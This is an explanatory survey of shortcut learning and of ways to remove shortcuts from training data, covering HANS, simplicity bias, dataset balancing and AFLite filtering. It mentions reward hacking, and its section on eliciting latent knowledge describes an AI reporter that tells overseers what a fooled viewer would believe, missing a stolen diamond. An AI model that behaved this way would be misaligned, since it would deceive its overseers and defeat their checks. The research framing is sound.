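# Removing shortcuts from training data so that models learn the general algorithm

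## What is a shortcut, and why try to remove it from the data?

Shortcut learning is a common failure of machine-learning systems in which a model scores well on examples like those it was trained on, but does so by using an easier rule than the one its designers intended. An image classifier that labels cows correctly may be relying on the grass around them, and so miss a cow on a beach. A network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. It did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) groups these and many other cases under the name "shortcut learning".

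One remedy is to change the training data or the reward system so that the shortcut no longer helps the model score well. The model may then have to learn the intended rule to get a good score. How reliably this works has to be tested by experiment.

### The judge, the actor and the overlap rule

Natural language inference is the task of judging whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). For example, "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor". A human reader can tell by working out who paid whom. A much cruder rule, that the hypothesis follows whenever all its words appear in the premise, gives the same answer. But if the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", the rule still gives "follows", even though the hypothesis no longer does.

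The training distribution is the population of sentence pairs from which the training examples come. Developers usually test a model on more pairs from that population, and the overlap rule will pass this test if overlap and entailment go together there. An out-of-distribution test uses pairs from somewhere else, often from a set built so that the overlap rule fails. Geirhos and colleagues use the two tests to sort decision rules into nested groups. Only some of all possible rules fit the training examples. Some of those rely on memorisation and fail on new examples from the same distribution. Shortcuts pass the first test but fail when the distribution changes. The intended algorithm, the general procedure that the designers want, is correct on every valid input, so it passes both tests.

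"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a very small demonstration in which a simple network learned to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but did no better than random guessing when the shapes were moved, because it had learned to classify them by location. Location and shape both fitted every training image, so the network could not have learned from those images that shape was the intended rule.

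The classic test of whether models rely on the overlap rule is HANS, a test set from McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019). *Right for the Wrong Reasons* tested four models trained on MNLI, a standard collection of about 393,000 crowd-written sentence pairs, on 30,000 new pairs generated from templates. The overlap rule, or one of two narrower versions of it, gives the right answer for half of the new pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. The models were almost perfect on the first half, but their accuracy on the second was mostly below 10%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Expert human annotators got 97% on a sample. The training data largely explain the models' results. MNLI had 2,158 pairs that supported the overlap rule and 261 that contradicted it, so the rule was right on 89% of the pairs it covered.

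The largest models no longer have this problem, but the small ones still do. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT, one of the four original models, still scores about 9.5% on the pairs where plain overlap misleads, though the score varies a lot between training runs. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4, given the task with no training examples, got 100% of such pairs right, but only 73.5% and 80% of the pairs where the two narrower rules mislead.

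Other shortcuts in the same data have lasted longer. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) deleted every noun from the test pairs, which makes many of them impossible for a person to judge. Systems that answered directly kept 36–72% of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI, but only 14–29% on ANLI, whose hypotheses people wrote to fool strong models. Model size made little difference. Only a model that reasons before answering kept about the same share on both. To rule out memory of old benchmarks, the researchers also commissioned 368 new pairs, some in MNLI's style and some without its telltale cues. All eight large language models held up better on the MNLI-style pairs. So the weakness is largely in the data, and any model that answers quickly can pick it up.

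### Why training settles on the easier rule

A neural network starts with random weights, and gradient descent adjusts them in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the current error. A feature that is easy for the network to detect produces large, consistent adjustments from the start. Once a rule based on that feature handles most of the examples, little error remains, so the weights barely move toward the harder rule that would handle the rest.

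In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved a version of this for a small network. In their task, the label depends on whether two input bits differ, while a third bit agrees with the label most of the time. The network learns the third bit first, exponentially fast, and the growth of this shortcut suppresses the two-bit rule. When exceptions to the shortcut become rare enough, accuracy tends to 100% where the shortcut holds and to 0% where it fails, even with roughly enough data to learn the two-bit rule if the shortcut were absent. They also have preliminary evidence that with a fixed share of exceptions, the network eventually learns the two-bit rule but keeps the shortcut too.

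Researchers call the general tendency to rely on simple features "simplicity bias." *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by how few straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the two classes as well as that feature allows. In one experiment, the data had one feature that needed a single straight cut but predicted the class correctly only 95% of the time, and others that needed six pieces but always predicted it correctly. The trained networks scored about 95%. Their accuracy did not change when all the perfect features were scrambled, but fell to 50% when the simple one was. An extensive search over training settings did not help. When the researchers removed the simple feature from the data, the same kinds of network reached 100% on the complex features with the same amount of data. This result is among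 the clearest evidence for removing shortcuts, but it comes from synthetic data in which the experimenters knew every feature and could delete one outright.

Simplicity is only part of why models rely on a feature. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, the probability that it indicates the correct label, from its availability, how easily the model can extract it from the input. They generated data from two hidden features and varied availability by scaling one feature up relative to the other, which is roughly what happens when a background fills most of a photograph. Then they measured how much more each trained model relied on the shortcut than a statistically optimal classifier would. A sufficiently available shortcut that was 85% predictive could draw a network away from a core feature that was 90% predictive.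 Linear models showed little of this bias, but one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and extra depth made it worse.

For anyone editing a dataset, the distinction matters. Editing the examples changes predictivity directly: add enough pairs in which overlap misleads and overlap stops predicting the label. Availability depends mostly on the form of the input and on the network, and word overlap remains just as easy to detect afterwards. (The two are not wholly independent. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation with the label.)

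Having the right knowledge doesn't stop a model from using a shortcut either. BERT did well on grammatical tests that require telling subject from object, yet it scored 0% on the HANS pairs that swap the two. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, where they asked language models questions such as which of two rivers is longer. Surface cues predicted the smaller models' answers better than the models' own estimates of the lengths did. Larger models used their own estimates more selectively, and models of every size relied on their estimates more when they wrote out their reasoning.

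The strength of the pull depends partly on the training method. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows that ordinary gradient descent learns patterns one at a time, strongest first, at least in simplified linear networks, whereas an idealised form of Muon, a newer optimiser, learns them all together. *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) adds that the noise from small training batches restores the one-at-a-time order. Gradients are not the only source of the pull. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) cites work in which methods that use no gradients also found simple solutions, perhaps because far more settings of the weights implement a simple rule than a complex one.

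A useful way to put all this into numbers comes from Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They treat learning as choosing the rule *p* with the lowest total cost in bits:

cost = L(*p*) + N × D(*p*)

Here L(*p*) is the length of the rule's description, N is the number of training examples, and D(*p*) is the average number of extra bits per example needed to correct the rule's predictions. A shortcut has a small L and a large D. With few examples, the shortcut needs fewer bits in total, but with enough of them, correcting its errors takes more bits than a better rule's longer description adds. On images of coloured digits, the dataset sizes at which real networks switched from one feature to another closely tracked the predicted sizes (a correlation of 0.976), and networks stopped using noisier shortcuts at smaller dataset sizes.

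### A toy case and two claims

Suppose a training set has 1,000 sentence pairs, half labeled "follows" and half "does not follow". The overlap rule is right on 900 pairs and wrong on 100, with the errors split evenly between the two labels, so a model that uses only overlap scores 90%. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) calls the 900 pairs shortcut-consistent examples and the 100 anti-shortcut examples. It calls the fraction that is shortcut-consistent, here 0.9, the spurious ratio. MNLI's actual ratio for overlap is close to that.

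If we cut the 900 examples to 100, again evenly across the labels, 200 examples remain in total. The overlap rule is right on 100 of them, so it scores 50%, no better than chance. The intended algorithm still scores 100%.

The proposal is to do this deliberately, and it rests on two separate claims. The abandonment claim is that a model trained on such data will stop using the shortcut. The replacement claim is that the model will learn the intended algorithm instead. People often treat these as one claim because both are true when the method works, as in the experiment by Shah and colleagues.

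The compression formula shows that a model can abandon the shortcut without learning the intended algorithm. In the original 1,000 examples, correcting the overlap rule's errors takes about 0.47 bits per example, or 469 bits in all. An intended algorithm that takes 400 bits to describe and makes no errors therefore gives a shorter description. After the cut, the overlap rule saves nothing, so the abandonment claim holds. But memorising all 200 remaining labels takes only 200 bits, half as many as the intended algorithm, so the cut has also removed the reason to learn anything general. Had the designers reached 50% by adding 800 anti-shortcut examples instead, memorising would have taken 1,800 bits, and the intended algorithm would have been far shorter. Real networks are not ideal compressors, and Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining reduces the bits needed to describe complex rules,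 but the arithmetic is reason enough to treat the two claims separately.

In a real case, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI and retrained the models, which mostly did very well on HANS. To check for memorised templates, they then withheld some sentence types from the added data and tested on those. BERT handled some of them, but it scored 0% on passive sentences where the hypothesis does follow, like the judge and the actor above. The added data still contained many passive sentences where the hypothesis does not follow, so BERT had probably replaced one shortcut with another, learning that a passive premise means "does not follow". The original 261 contradicting pairs also allowed another shortcut. In 133 of them, the premise had a negation and the hypothesis had none, so a model could account for these with a rule about negation and keep the overlap rule everywhere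 else.

A good score where the shortcut fails is thus weak evidence that the model has replaced the shortcut. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, illustrate this with a question that many chatbots got wrong: should you walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? The correct answer is "drive", because the car has to be there, but a model that always says "drive" would also get it right. So they paired each question with a near-copy that removes the hidden requirement, such as a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card. On 100 such scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 was right every time the requirement applied, but still acted as if it applied in 18% of trials where it did not.

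Designers can remove shortcuts from training data in five main ways. They can delete examples whose labels a simple model can already guess (adversarial filtering). In *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference dataset with three labels, guessing from word overlap alone gave the correct label for 57% of the unfiltered examples and 40% of the final hard set. They can add counterexamples, often minimally edited copies of existing examples with the label changed (counterfactually augmented data). They can resample or reweight the data so that every combination of label and shortcut feature counts equally. They can generate synthetic data and control the cues directly, as *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) does with logic problems, adding one rule to make an unprovable statement provable and removing another to keep the surface features balanced. In reinforcement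 learning, where a model acts in an environment and scoring code rewards the result, they can fix the tasks and the scoring so that reward hacking, which means collecting reward through a loophole, no longer works.

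## When does a shortcut earn nothing, and can a dataset reach that point?

All of these methods are meant to change the data so that using the shortcut no longer raises a model's score. This condition has two definitions, and a dataset can satisfy one without the other.

### Two kinds of independence

Marginal independence means that the shortcut, taken alone, gives no information about the label:

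P(label | shortcut) = P(label)

Conditional independence means that the shortcut gives no further information to anyone who already knows the core features, the parts of the input that the intended algorithm uses:

P(label | shortcut, core) = P(label | core)

Suppose that who did what to whom determines every label in the toy set of 1,000 sentence pairs. Conditional independence then holds from the start, because a reader who has worked out the meaning learns nothing more about the label by counting shared words. Marginal independence doesn't hold, because counting shared words gets 90% of the labels right. Cutting the 900 shortcut-consistent pairs to 100 creates marginal independence, and conditional independence still holds.

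*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that ordinary training picks up a shortcut even when a model could get every label right from the core features alone, so conditional independence is not enough to prevent it. This happens on Waterbirds, a set of bird photos in which the bird's body determines the label and the background only correlates with it, and on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces in which hair colour determines the label and gender correlates with it. To find out why, the researchers trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples, each a list of 300 numbers. One number always matched the label, another was ten times as large and matched the label 90% of the time, and the rest were noise. The classifier got every training example right but scored below 40% on a test set where the large number matched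 the label only 10% of the time.

Many sets of weights fit such data perfectly. Gradient descent with the usual loss function moves towards the max-margin solution, the smallest weights that put every training example on the correct side of the boundary by at least a fixed margin. A small weight on the large number is enough to classify nine-tenths of the examples correctly, and the classifier can fit the exceptions by memorising their noise. The researchers also designed loss functions that push all examples towards the same margin, which is possible in the linear task only by using the perfect feature. These loss functions reduced shortcut learning on several vision and language tasks without changing the data.

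The result also shows that a definition still in use misses some shortcuts. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, call a feature spurious if, in training but not in deployment, it adds information about the target beyond what the core feature provides. Models rely on the background in Waterbirds, but this definition does not count it as spurious because the bird's body already determines the label.

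Marginal independence is more useful to a dataset designer, at least under the assumptions that Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, set out. The label must affect the input only through the core features, the model must be able to recover those features from the input, and every combination of label and shortcut must occur in the data. If the label and the shortcut are then independent, the best possible predictor uses the core features alone, and its expected error stays the same however the correlation changes later. Designers can get there by giving each example a weight:

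weight = P(label) × P(shortcut) / P(label, shortcut)

In the toy set, each shortcut-consistent pair gets a weight of 0.25/0.45, or about 0.56, and each anti-shortcut pair gets 0.25/0.05, or 5. Each group then has a total weight of 500. But the anti-shortcut group has only 100 pairs, so the result depends heavily on which 100 are in the set. Makar and colleagues add a penalty during training partly to reduce this variance.

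The assumption about recovering the core features can fail. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the model sees two noisy measurements, one of the label minus the shortcut and one of the label plus the shortcut. Adding the two cancels the shortcut. But the second measurement is less noisy, so the best predictor gives it more weight, and its predictions still depend partly on the shortcut, even when the shortcut is independent of the label. If the shortcut later runs opposite to the label, this predictor can do worse than one that ignores the input. The researchers therefore also require that the shortcut add no information about the label once the model's internal representation is known. Choosing examples cannot guarantee this, so the training method has to help enforce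 it.

### A test for single words

Designers rarely know in advance which features are shortcuts. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) propose to avoid the question by requiring every simple feature to be marginally independent of the label. In a competency problem, each label is equally likely given any single feature, and for text the features are mostly words. "Amazing" usually appears in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear after "not" or in a sarcastic remark, and wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. The correlation comes from how people write reviews, and they conclude that all such correlations are spurious in a test of language understanding.

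People don't naturally produce data like this. Gardner and colleagues model a writer who draws from balanced examples but rejects each negative example containing "amazing" with probability *r* and draws another. The positive share of examples containing "amazing" then becomes 1/(2 − *r*), or two-thirds if the writer rejects half of the negative ones. Collecting more data in the same way never brings the share back to one-half. Hiring more writers helps only as far as their habits differ, because a shared habit does not average out.

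More data does make the bias easier to detect. The test compares the observed share *p̂* of one label among the *n* examples that contain a word with the share *p*₀ that one would expect without bias:

z = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*)

Suppose a word appears in 400 examples, 240 of them in one class, and the expected share is 0.5. The observed share is 0.6 and the denominator of z is 0.025, so z is 4, which chance alone would very rarely produce. If the word appears in only 25 examples, 15 of them in that class, the share is still 0.6, but the denominator is 0.1 and z is only 1, which often happens by chance.

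z measures the strength of the evidence for a bias, so a word can have a large z while helping a model very little. For example, a word that leans only 51 to 49 toward one label reaches a z of 4 if it appears in 40,000 examples.

Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, a large inference dataset with three labels, so *p*₀ was one-third. Because they tested 28,000 words, they used a strict threshold, equivalent to a z of about 5. A very large number of words exceeded it, including some that seem innocuous. The words "for" and "to" had the highest z for "neutral" (neither entailed nor contradicted), and "there" had the highest for "entailment".

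Gardner and colleagues trained ALBERT, a small language model, on SNLI, then gave it single words in place of sentences to see whether it had learned these leanings. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. The model's average probability for that label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the high-z words. On RTE, a dataset about a hundredth the size, the gap for another model was 2 points. They concede that one-word inputs are very unnatural, so the model may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

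### Why balanced words are not enough

Suppose a label is the exclusive-or of two features, so it is 1 when exactly one of them is present and 0 otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common, the two features together determine the label, but neither helps predict it alone. The z-statistic for each feature would be zero.

*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) uses negation to build a training set of four phrases: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label and the set satisfies the competency condition. A model could fit the set by learning what the words mean or by memorising the four phrases. A model that memorised them would label "not very good" positive, because it contains "very good".

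The natural next step is to balance pairs of words too, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million pairs and about 167 billion triples. Even the pairs are hard to check, because running 50 million tests at the same strictness raises the threshold to a z of about 6.25. A pair that splits 60 to 40 between two labels would need to occur almost 1,000 times to reach it. Most pairs in a real dataset are far rarer than that, so a model could learn many small biases that the test would miss.

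Balancing also has a limit in principle. Balancing the pairs in the exclusive-or data would require adding a copy of each input with the opposite label, and then no model could learn anything. Schwartz and Stanovsky extend this to text. If the longest document has *n* words, balancing every combination of up to *n* words leaves nothing to learn, since each whole document is one of those combinations. They leave open whether there is a point at which no spurious correlations remain but there is still enough signal to learn from, and whether any balancing method could find it.

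The argument rules out balancing everything, but designers might still be able to balance the combinations that make up shortcuts and leave alone those that make up the intended rule. To do that, they have to know which is which.

### Would a balanced dataset be desirable?

Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that the sweet spot is desirable. People leave most of what they mean unsaid, and readers fill the gaps with defaults. A reader in 2022 who was asked, without context, who the US president was would rightly have answered Joe Biden, though the answer would change if the conversation were about 2019 or a television drama. Similarly, people are usually happy to receive a gift, and elephants are usually taller than zebras. A fully balanced dataset would need as many disappointed recipients as happy ones, and a model trained on it would lose a sensible guess for when the text leaves the answer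 out. Schwartz and Stanovsky do want to remove defaults that are social stereotypes.

They suggest three alternatives:

- **Richer contexts.** Add negation, sarcasm, humour and metaphor to the data, so that models learn how context changes a word's usual effect.
- **Permission to abstain.** Let models decline to answer or ask for more information. The researchers gave a sentiment classifier a reviewer's remark that, to their great surprise, the film had turned out different from what they expected. The remark doesn't reveal whether the surprise was pleasant, but the model called it positive with 99.99% confidence.
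- **Fewer training examples.** Give a pretrained model a handful of examples, or none, so that it never sees most of the annotators' habits.

The last of these is now routine with large language models. Schwartz and Stanovsky warned that pretraining could itself introduce spurious correlations, and GPT-4, given no training examples, made errors on parts of HANS, which fits that warning. They also grant that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalisation, but they object to relying on it to remove all of them.

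Eisenstein (2022) gave a different reply to Gardner and colleagues at about the same time. *Informativeness and Invariance* distinguishes whether a word predicts the label from whether changing the word would change the label, which the competency condition treats as one question. Suppose that reviewers tend to praise pizza and complain about sushi, so that 80% of pizza reviews are positive. "Pizza" then predicts the label, but swapping it for "sushi" in a given review doesn't change the sentiment. This shortcut is worth removing because another group of reviewers might prefer sushi.

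Negation gives the reverse case, in which words affect the label without predicting it. If "was" and "wasn't" are equally common, and each appears equally often with "delicious" and "disappointing", no single word predicts the sentiment, but changing either word in a review flips it. The data satisfy the competency condition even though the label depends on both words. In Eisenstein's toy grammar, full balance also requires half of all favourable reviews to be phrased like "the pizza wasn't disappointing", which would not happen in any natural collection of reviews. Larger grammars add more such constraints. Eisenstein concludes that designers need knowledge of the task to say which correlations are spurious, and should target words that predict the label without affecting it.

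*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) draws a similar distinction between irrelevant features and features that are necessary but insufficient. A director's name is irrelevant to whether a review is positive, while a word like "not" is necessary but insufficient because a model must consider it together with the rest of the sentence. Word overlap is also necessary but insufficient, since replacing a shared word in an entailed hypothesis usually breaks the entailment. Joshi and colleagues found that balancing works for irrelevant features but does not make a model's accuracy independent of the necessary ones.

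Their results also make the HANS scores harder to interpret. RoBERTa-large, a stronger relative of BERT, scored 56% on the HANS pairs whose hypothesis does not follow from the premise, but 94% on such pairs with high overlap in MNLI. BERT scored 13% and 83%. HANS uses constructions, such as passives, that are rare in MNLI, so some of the failures may come from unfamiliar grammar rather than reliance on overlap.

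### Cues that come from the logic itself

Generating data by computer instead of using natural language might avoid these difficulties. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) did this with SimpleLogic, a set of problems made without annotators. Each problem lists some facts, such as that Alice is smart, and some rules, such as that anyone smart and cautious is sad. The model must say whether a further statement about Alice follows. The adjectives come from a list of 150 and have no meaning beyond the rules. Each problem uses at most 30 of them and requires at most six steps of reasoning. The correct method for every problem is to keep applying the rules to known facts until nothing new follows.

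BERT can carry out this method. The researchers set its weights by hand so that each layer performed one step of reasoning, and this version solved every problem of up to ten steps. They then trained ordinary BERT models on 560,000 problems from each of two generators. The "rules first" generator picks facts and rules at random and works out the answers. The "labels first" generator decides which statements are true and then picks facts and rules that fit. Either generator can produce any problem in the set, so a model that had learned the method would do well on both. The results on six-step problems were:

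| Training problems | Test problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Labels first | 57.3% |
| Labels first | Labels first | 99.0% |
| Labels first | Rules first | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 95.6% |
| Both | Labels first, with more alternative proofs | 55.2% |

The models trained on one generator did little better than chance on some problems from the other. Training on both didn't fix this, because the models failed again after a small change to the labels-first generator.

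This is partly because some cues follow from logic. Adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so problems with more rules tend to have more provable statements. Among rules-first problems with 38 rules, the answer was "true" about half the time; with 80 rules, it was "true" 93% of the time. A model can therefore gain accuracy by counting rules, and almost any dataset will contain this cue unless its designers deliberately prevent it.

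Zhang and colleagues removed this one cue by discarding problems until "true" and "false" were equally common at each number of rules, up to 80. They kept the dataset's size and spread of rule counts unchanged. A model trained on the balanced data scored 68.1% on six-step labels-first problems, up from 57.3%, and did slightly better on the original rules-first problems too. The old model fell from 95.5% to 88.3% on the balanced test problems, which confirms that it had been counting rules. Removing the cue helped, but the correct method would score far higher than 68.1%.

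Balancing the answers meant throwing many problems away. For rule counts up to 80, it took ten times as many problems as the final dataset kept, and going up to 110 would have taken more than 100 times as many. Balancing combinations of cues takes even more. Of the problems with 15 facts, 90.8% had the answer "true". The share rose to 97.5% among those whose average rule length also fell in a narrow range, and to 99.1% among those that also had exactly 58 rules. If only 2.5% of a group has the rarer answer, filling half the group with it takes 20 times as many problems. If only 0.9% has it, that takes about 56 times as many, and that is for just one combination of three cues. The researchers argue that there are countless others, some too complex for a person to think of.

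These figures are for balancing a dataset by generating problems blindly and discarding most of them. Building each true problem alongside a nearly identical false one, as in the logic data in the previous section, could take much less computation. But it would still balance only the cues that the designers had thought to control.

### When the labels are human judgements

In SimpleLogic, a computer can work out the correct label for every problem. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider what happens when labels come from people who can be fooled. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part predicts what the camera will show after a given series of actions, and a second part, the reporter, answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter by watching the video and labelling the answers.

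Two different reporters would do well. The "direct translator" reads the answer from the system's internal model of what happened in the vault, and the "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would say. Their answers match whenever the person is right, but differ if a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake. The system's model may include the swap, but the human simulator would say the diamond is there because the person would.

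Adding cases that fool the labeller to the training data doesn't help, because the labeller would label them wrongly. The human simulator would match those wrong labels, and only the direct translator would lose points. No training example can penalise the shortcut, because the shortcut is to predict what the labeller would say, and that is the label. The conditional independence is the reverse of what we need, because once we know what the labeller would say, knowing the truth doesn't help us predict the label.

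Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to get better labels. The person labelling the data could be the one who tampered with the vault, and would then know things a viewer would miss. Their labels would penalise a reporter that imitates the viewer, but not one that reasons as well as possible using human concepts. AI assistants could teach people new concepts, but the system might still represent things that neither the people nor their assistants understand. These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues claim that labels like these cannot rule out the human simulator, but not that training would produce it. The outcome would depend on which reporter training happens to favour.

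They therefore look for explicit ways to favour the direct translator. One later proposal, in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, rewards reporters whose answers change when the system's internal state changes. But a human simulator could also pass this test by using the internal state as a random seed to choose among answers a person would find plausible.

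## Does deleting the examples that are easy to guess work?

Adversarial filtering deletes the examples that a simple model reliably guesses correctly, whatever cue the model used, so designers don't need to know the cues in advance, as they do with balancing. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) tested the best-known version, AFLite, on synthetic, language and image data in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*.

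### One round of AFLite

AFLite first turns each example into a fixed list of numbers. For SNLI, the researchers trained RoBERTa-large on a random tenth of the data, which they did not use again, and took the numbers from the model's final layer before the output. Because the numbers never change, the rest of the process needs only linear classifiers, which take little compute to train.

In each round, AFLite splits the remaining examples at random into a training part and a held-out part, trains a linear classifier on the first and records its predictions on the second. It repeats this for many splits (64 for SNLI). An example's predictability score is the share of correct predictions for it when it was held out. AFLite then deletes the *k* examples with the highest scores, as long as they reach a threshold, and starts another round. It stops when fewer than *k* examples reach the threshold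 or the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

Suppose six sentence pairs remain, *k* is 2 and the threshold is 0.75:

| Pair | Times held out | Correct guesses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| B | 8 | 7 | 0.88 |
| C | 10 | 8 | 0.80 |
| D | 9 | 5 | 0.56 |
| E | 8 | 2 | 0.25 |
| F | 10 | 1 | 0.10 |

AFLite deletes A and B. C also reaches the threshold, but AFLite can delete only two pairs in this round, so C stays. In the next round, the classifiers train without A and B. If C was easy only because it shared a cue with them, its score might drop to 0.6, and AFLite would keep it. If C still scored 0.8, AFLite would delete it and then stop. The classifiers almost always get F wrong, perhaps because it is an anti-shortcut example or because somebody mislabelled it, and AFLite keeps it in either case.

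Repeated filtering leaves a harder dataset than filtering once. When Le Bras and colleagues deleted the same number of SNLI examples in one pass with one model, RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the resulting dataset, compared with 62.6% after full AFLite.

### Training on what is left

The synthetic data consisted of points in concentric circles, labelled by circle, so no straight line could separate the classes. The researchers gave 75% of the points extra features that revealed the class to a linear classifier. Across four versions of the data, filtering cut a linear classifier's accuracy from 74–84% to 51–53%, about the same as random guessing. A more flexible classifier, which could learn the circles, fell from 84–97% to 71–91%. AFLite had removed most of the shortcut and left the intended rule learnable. But this was a favourable case, because the filter's linear classifiers could not learn the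 intended rule and so could not use it to decide which examples to delete.

On SNLI, AFLite cut 550,000 training examples to 182,000. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on the full set, on the filtered set and on a random subset of the same size. They then tested each model on the HANS pairs whose hypothesis does not follow from the premise:

| Training data | Plain overlap | Narrower rule: subsequence | Narrower rule: constituent |
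|---|---|---|---|
| Full, 550,000 | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Random, 182,000 | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| Filtered, 182,000 | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |

The model trained on the filtered set did better than one trained on three times as much unfiltered data, and much better than one trained after random deletion. This is good evidence that the choice of examples mattered, but weaker evidence that the model learned to infer, because a model that always answered "does not follow" would score 100% on these pairs. The filtered set also had many more neutral examples than contradictions, and this change in the mix of labels may have affected the model's answers.

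The gains were also mostly limited to HANS. On seven categories from two other test collections, the model trained on filtered data scored within three percentage points of the model trained on the full set, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. After further training on ANLI's own examples, the model that started from filtered data scored 0.8 to 6.6 points higher across ANLI's three rounds.

The results were less encouraging for images. The researchers kept 40% of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are very hard for image classifiers. Their best model's accuracy fell from 20.6% with all the data to 10.4% after filtering, which was only slightly better than the 8.5% after random deletion. Le Bras and colleagues suggest that language models need less task data because they start from strong pretrained representations, which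 the image models lacked.

### A harder benchmark is not a better model

In the paper's most striking result, RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI fell from 92% to 62%. For this experiment, the researchers filtered the training set more strictly, to 92,000 examples, and also applied the filter to the test data. RoBERTa still reached 88.3% with a random training set of about that size, so the smaller amount of training data explains little of the fall.

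The fall doesn't show whether training improved, though, because the test itself had changed. AFLite had deleted the examples that classifiers using RoBERTa's own features could guess, so RoBERTa was almost bound to do worse on the rest. Its accuracy would also fall if the deleted examples were simply easy. One of them pairs a man in a green apron smiling behind a food stand with the hypothesis "A man smiles", which a model that understood both sentences would get right. AFLite kept an example that pairs an older gentleman speaking at a podium with the hypothesis that a man is giving a speech. Its label is "neutral", which many readers would dispute. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Testing whether filtering trains a better model requires keeping the test fixed and changing only the training data, as in the HANS comparison.

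Filtering began as a way to build harder tests. In SWAG (2018), a model must choose what happens next in a described scene. Zellers and colleagues generated wrong endings by machine and replaced those a model could easily spot, retraining the model each time. HellaSwag (2019) used a variant of this method. Le Bras and colleagues point out that such a procedure takes a lot of computation, needs a source of new wrong answers, and may let a model succeed by telling machine-written text from human text. *WinoGrande* (2019), a set of puzzles about what an ambiguous word refers to, introduced AFLite, an alternative that needs less computation and only deletes examples. *WinoGrande* started with 53,000 problems and used up 6,000 of them to train the model that supplied the representations.

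BERT came close to human accuracy on SWAG within months of its release, and much larger language models later came close on HellaSwag. The newer models may have had more real ability, or they may have found shortcuts that the filter's model missed.

The SNLI experiments suggest that both can happen at once. Le Bras and colleagues also filtered SNLI using features from an older, weaker model. On that version, another older model scored 61.5%, BERT 74.7% and RoBERTa 78.9%, not far below the human 82.3%. So a stronger model regained much of the accuracy lost to filtering with a weaker one. But a RoBERTa model given only the hypothesis still scored 53.6%, well above the one-third expected from random guessing, though unequal label counts may explain some of the difference. The remaining 25 points came from using the two sentences together, but the scores don't show whether RoBERTa worked out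 what follows from the premise or used another cue, such as word overlap.

### Using a weaker network to find shortcuts

AFLite's classifiers are simple, but their inputs come from a powerful model that has already trained on the task. A label may therefore be easy to guess because the powerful model has done the hard part. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, instead use a network too small to learn much besides shortcuts. Their reasoning is that if a hard problem seems to have a trivial solution, the solution is probably a shortcut. They also keep every example and only reduce the influence of the suspicious ones:

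weight = 1 − P(correct label | image)

P is the probability the small network assigns to the correct label. If P is 0.98 for one image and 0.60 for another, their weights are 0.02 and 0.40, so the second image counts twenty times as much in the large network's training.

They tried this on all 45 pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. In 30% of the training images, they planted either a three-pixel line, red for one class and blue for the other, or a faint pattern of noise. With ordinary training, the large network did very well when the planted cue matched the class, but badly when they swapped the cues. With the weights, its accuracy was similarly high with matching cues, swapped cues and no cues.

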